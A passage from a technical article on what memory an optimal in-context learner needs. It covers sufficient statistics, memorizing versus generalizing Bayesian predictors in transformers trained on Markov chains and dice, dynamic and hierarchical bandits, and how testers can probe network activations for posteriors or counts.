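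| Observations from a hidden state that changes | the posterior over the next hidden state | apply Bayes' rule, then allow for a change of state |
| Observations from one of a short list of known distributions | the posterior over the list | apply Bayes' rule to each entry |

Exchangeable observations, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias, are independent once the hidden parameter is known. Earlier flips therefore affect the prediction only through what they reveal about the bias, and a sufficient statistic keeps all of that information.

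With a changing hidden state, the next observation depends on the past only through the next state z:

P(next observation | history) = Σ P(next observation | z) × P(z | history),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The first factor is the same in every episode, so the network can keep it in its weights. The memory has to supply only the second factor, the posterior over z. The same formula covers a short list of distributions, with z as the entry that generated the data.

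Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a network predicts exchangeable data perfectly from its activations after n observations, those activations are a sufficient statistic. The proof treats each n separately, so it does not show that the activations distinguish one head from three heads and a tail, as a recurrent memory must.

A test of the theory for hidden states used sequences with four states and 64 symbols. A linear probe on the latest position agreed with the exact posterior about the most likely next state in 90.8% of cases. Agreement was lower for the state behind the latest symbol (86.5%) and for the last state in the single most likely sequence of states (80.8%). The difference between 90.8% and 86.5% is weak evidence about what the network stores, because the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of those of the current state. A plain linear probe that can read the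 current probabilities can therefore read the next ones too.

For the short list, each sequence consisted of points drawn uniformly from one of 784 rectangles on a grid. The probe identified the rectangle in 87.3% of cases after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With grid cells of unequal width, the figures were 66.0% and 88.5%.

The network can produce this result by storing five numbers instead of 784 probabilities: the number of points and the four edges of the smallest box around them. These determine the whole posterior because a rectangle that contains all n points has a likelihood of 1/areaⁿ, and any other rectangle has a likelihood of zero. A tester should look for such a compact summary before choosing a long list of probabilities as the target.

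If a six-sided die is drawn from a list of known dice, the counts of the six faces always determine the posterior over the list, just as the counts of heads and tails do for a grid of coin biases. With three dice on the list, the posterior has only two free numbers, so a network can predict optimally by storing those instead of the counts. With 1,024 dice, the posterior has 1,023 free numbers, so the six counts are a much shorter summary.

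### The number of training tasks

Whether a network has only a short list of tasks to consider depends on its training set. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares networks to two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor uses a prior over only the tasks in the training set, while the generalizing predictor uses the full distribution from which those tasks came.

Suppose training used only coins with biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, originally drawn from a flat prior. After 20 heads in a row, the memorizing predictor gives a probability of 0.75 for another head, because no coin in training had a higher bias. The generalizing predictor gives 21/22, or about 0.95. A tester can run this check without inspecting the network's internals.

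The memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for episodes that use the training coins. A network that behaves as if it had the full prior does slightly worse on those coins but much better on new ones. If the environment draws a new bias for every episode, as in the coin task described at the start, the list of training coins is effectively unlimited and the two predictors make the same predictions.

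In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) measured where the switch occurs. They trained 16-layer transformers on regression problems, and six-layer transformers on dice and on Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. Three major tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and 1 to 1,024 minor tasks supplied the other 10%.

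Each network's score is the logarithm of a ratio, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the memorizing predictor divided by its divergence from the generalizing one. A negative score means the network is closer to the memorizing predictor. The table gives the scores for Markov chains.

| Number of minor chains | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor chains share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | +0.90 | +2.99 |
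| Each minor chain keeps the share it had with 64 | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 | – |

In the first row, the score changes sign at about 150 minor chains. In the second row it stays negative, so the shortage of data per chain causes the switch, not the number of chains itself. With 1,024 chains, constant shares would add up to more than the whole training set. When Yan and colleagues gave each chain half the constant share, the score was +1.75. The switch also depended on the size of the network. It came at about 30 minor chains with activations of 32 numbers, and at about 390 with activations of 512.

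*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern in a related model of text. Learning a general predictor that is linear in the token counts requires an amount of data that does not depend on the number of tasks, whereas specializing to the training tasks requires enough data to learn every parameter of every task. With enough tasks, training therefore produces the count-based predictor first and later replaces it with the specialized one.

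Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten symbols. The networks memorized the chains when there were fewer than about 94. When there were more, they abruptly learned to predict from the transition frequencies in the sequence, but with longer training they eventually shifted towards memorizing. This shift came later as the number of chains grew, and from that trend Gibson and colleagues estimate that it would no longer happen above about 7,000 chains.

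The lower threshold depends on which solution the network learns faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general solution, and rose tenfold when they helped the network memorize by indicating which chain each sequence came from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* also reports that transformers trained on only eight Markov chains temporarily used the general solution. So there is no universal number of tasks above which a tester can expect counts, and whether a network stores counts may change during training.

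### What the two kinds of solution store

In a network that memorizes, the posterior over the list of training tasks is a better target for a probe than counts. Yan and colleagues averaged the activations for each of three training tasks. In the middle layers, a sequence's activations lay close to a weighted average of these three means, and the weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the outputs moved towards the corresponding mixture of predictions. For dice, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This network stores the probabilities in a linear form, so a linear probe for them is appropriate.

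Using linear decoders, Gibson and colleagues similarly found that the vector summarizing the sequence in the memorizing networks appeared to encode the posterior over chains, not the transition statistics. When they copied this vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities.

Both solutions can exist in one network. For dice, Yan and colleagues suppressed the directions that distinguished the three major tasks. This raised the loss on those tasks by 211% of the amount by which seeing the sequence had lowered it, and the loss on new dice by 12%, measured the same way. They then suppressed six other directions, nearly orthogonal to the first set, which they had chosen for their effect on the minor tasks. By the same measure, the loss rose by 96% on new dice and 4% on the major tasks. Percentages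 above 100 are possible because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component.

The six directions contained running statistics of the sequence. The logarithms of the smoothed frequencies explained 35% of their variance in the first layer and 88% in the last. Yan and colleagues did not compare these logarithms with raw counts, so the result does not show which of the two the network uses as coordinates.

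All the networks in these experiments were transformers. The difference between the two predictors comes from the training data and also applies to recurrent agents, but the thresholds may not. The general solution in Gibson and colleagues' networks uses attention to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol. A recurrent network would have to keep a separate tally for each transition.

For a Markov chain with an unknown transition table, the optimal memory must hold the transition counts and the current symbol, not just the number of times each symbol appeared. For example, heads-heads-tails-tails and heads-tails-heads-tails both contain two heads and two tails, but the first has one transition from heads to tails and the second has two.

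### An arm whose payoff can switch

Suppose that an arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 in its good state and 0.2 in its bad state. After every turn it changes state with probability 0.1. Let p be the agent's probability that the arm is good on the coming turn. If the agent pulls the arm and receives a reward, Bayes' rule gives

p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

The arm may then change state, so the probability for the next turn is

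0.9p′ + 0.1(1 − p′) = 0.1 + 0.8p′.

If p starts at 0.5, a reward raises it to p′ = 0.8, and the probability for the next turn is 0.74. After a failure, the factors 0.8 and 0.2 in Bayes' rule swap. The table shows these probabilities over two pulls of the arm.

| Results so far | Successes and failures | Probability of the good state | Expected next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
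| success | (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| success, failure | (1, 1) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| failure, success | (1, 1) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two histories have the same counts but different posteriors, so the counts are not sufficient. Recent results matter more because the arm has had less time to change since they were observed. The order test also has to be interpreted differently here, because an agent that ends in the same memory state after both histories has lost information it needs.

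Old evidence also matters less over time because the arm can switch states. However many successes occur in a row, the probability of the good state never exceeds 0.87, and a single failure then lowers it to 0.60. If the arm could not switch, ten successes and one failure would leave the probability above 0.9999.

In a dynamic bandit, the posterior for an arm changes even while the agent pulls the other one. If arm A has given one success and the agent then spends five turns on arm B, the probability p that A is good falls from 0.74 to 0.58, while A's counts stay at (1, 0). A tester should therefore probe for p, or its log-odds, on every turn, as Kuo and colleagues did when they compared their agents with exact posteriors in dynamic bandits.

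A simple recurrent unit whose state fades over time can approximate this posterior, although the same fading makes it a poor counter of coin flips. When p is near one half, the exact update roughly adds log 4 to the log-odds after a success, or subtracts it after a failure, and then multiplies the result by 0.8. After a success followed by a failure, this approximation gives log-odds of −0.22, while the exact value is −0.27.

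For the changing coin that Foucault and colleagues studied, the exact posterior is a mixture with one component for each possible time of the latest jump. The number of components grows with the length of the sequence, so a network with a fixed-size memory has to approximate the posterior.

### Priors without a simple formula

Counts can be sufficient even when no short formula turns them into a prediction. Suppose both arms of a bandit come from the same machine, whose average payoff μ is unknown and has a flat prior. Given μ, each arm's bias is drawn independently from Beta(5μ, 5(1 − μ)). This prior is hierarchical because the distribution of the biases depends on μ, which has a distribution of its own.

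After three successes and one failure on arm B, the likelihood of μ is proportional to

5μ × (5μ + 1) × (5μ + 2) × 5(1 − μ).

Averaging over μ with these weights gives an expected reward of 0.62 for arm A, which the agent has never pulled, and 0.68 for arm B. With independent flat priors, the values would be 0.50 and 0.67. Each further pull adds a factor to the likelihood, but the four counts still determine every factor.

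The tester can still probe for the four counts. The conversion here is a numerical average over μ, and it needs the counts of both arms at once. The expected result of patching also differs. Replacing B's counts should change the agent's estimate of A's reward but not A's decoded counts.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers under both kinds of prior. Their sequences had five symbols, and the probabilities of the next symbol depended on the previous two. Under the independent prior, each of the 25 possible pairs had its own distribution, drawn from a flat Dirichlet. The optimal probability of a symbol is then

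(times the symbol followed this pair + 1) / (times this pair occurred + 5).

Under the hierarchical prior, pairs that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar distributions, so a network can learn about a rare pair from others with the same ending. The optimal prediction then has no comparable formula.

D'Angelo and colleagues show how attention can approximate it. The network compares the current pair with every earlier pair and adds a weighted vote for the symbol that followed. Full matches get the most weight, but partial matches also get some. A marker at the start of the sequence can add the same number of votes to every symbol, which serves as the 1 in the formula above.

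Under the independent prior, the trained transformers came close to the optimal predictor. Under the hierarchical prior, they predicted better than any formula that added a fixed constant to the counts. A hand-built version with only two trainable weights did about as well. The networks also gave more weight to matches on the more recent symbol, as the prior suggests. A tester would have to compare the networks with a numerical calculation of the posterior before claiming that they computed it exactly, because beating the fixed-constant formulas does not show this.

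### When only the choice of arm matters

A bandit agent trained only on reward needs to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different best choices now or later. With independent flat priors and no switching, the best last pull depends only on which arm has the higher posterior mean. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, the 1,540 possible sets of counts after 19 pulls reduce to one bit that records whether to pull A or B.

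With two pulls left, the agent needs to remember a little more, because it must choose an arm and then decide what to do after a success or a failure. The table gives the best plan for three sets of counts, each after 18 pulls.

| Arm A | Arm B | First pull | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (8, 6) | A | A | A |
| (9, 1) | (2, 6) | A | A | A |
| (1, 0) | (9, 8) | A | A | B |

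The top two rows have very different posteriors, with means of 0.67 and 0.83 for A and 0.56 and 0.30 for B. Because the best plan is the same in both, an optimal agent could put them in one memory state. In the bottom row, A's mean is also 0.67, but it is based on a single pull. A failure lowers it to 0.50, below B's 0.53, so the agent should then switch. In the top row, a failure lowers A's mean only to 0.57, still above B's 0.56. The amount of evidence matters with two pulls left, but not with one.

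At this point the agent needs only four plans. It starts with A or B, stays after a success, and either stays or switches after a failure. It never has to leave an arm that has just succeeded, because if the other arm still looked better after that success, pulling the other arm twice would have been the better plan. The 1,330 possible sets of counts after 18 pulls therefore reduce to four cases, which two bits can store.

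The agent may drop these distinctions, but doing so would not increase its reward. An LSTM that has counted for 18 turns would also need an extra mechanism to erase its counts at the end, so they may remain decodable to the last step even though they are no longer needed to choose an action.

If a probe fails to recover the counts late in an episode, the tester should check whether the confused histories require different plans. Confusing (3, 1) and (8, 6) with (9, 1) and (2, 6) does not reduce reward, but confusing the top and bottom rows can. The tester can also probe directly for the difference between the arms' values, which determines the next choice. Agents that also predict rewards, such as Kuo and colleagues' predictive agents, cannot merge the top two rows, because A's expected reward differs between them.
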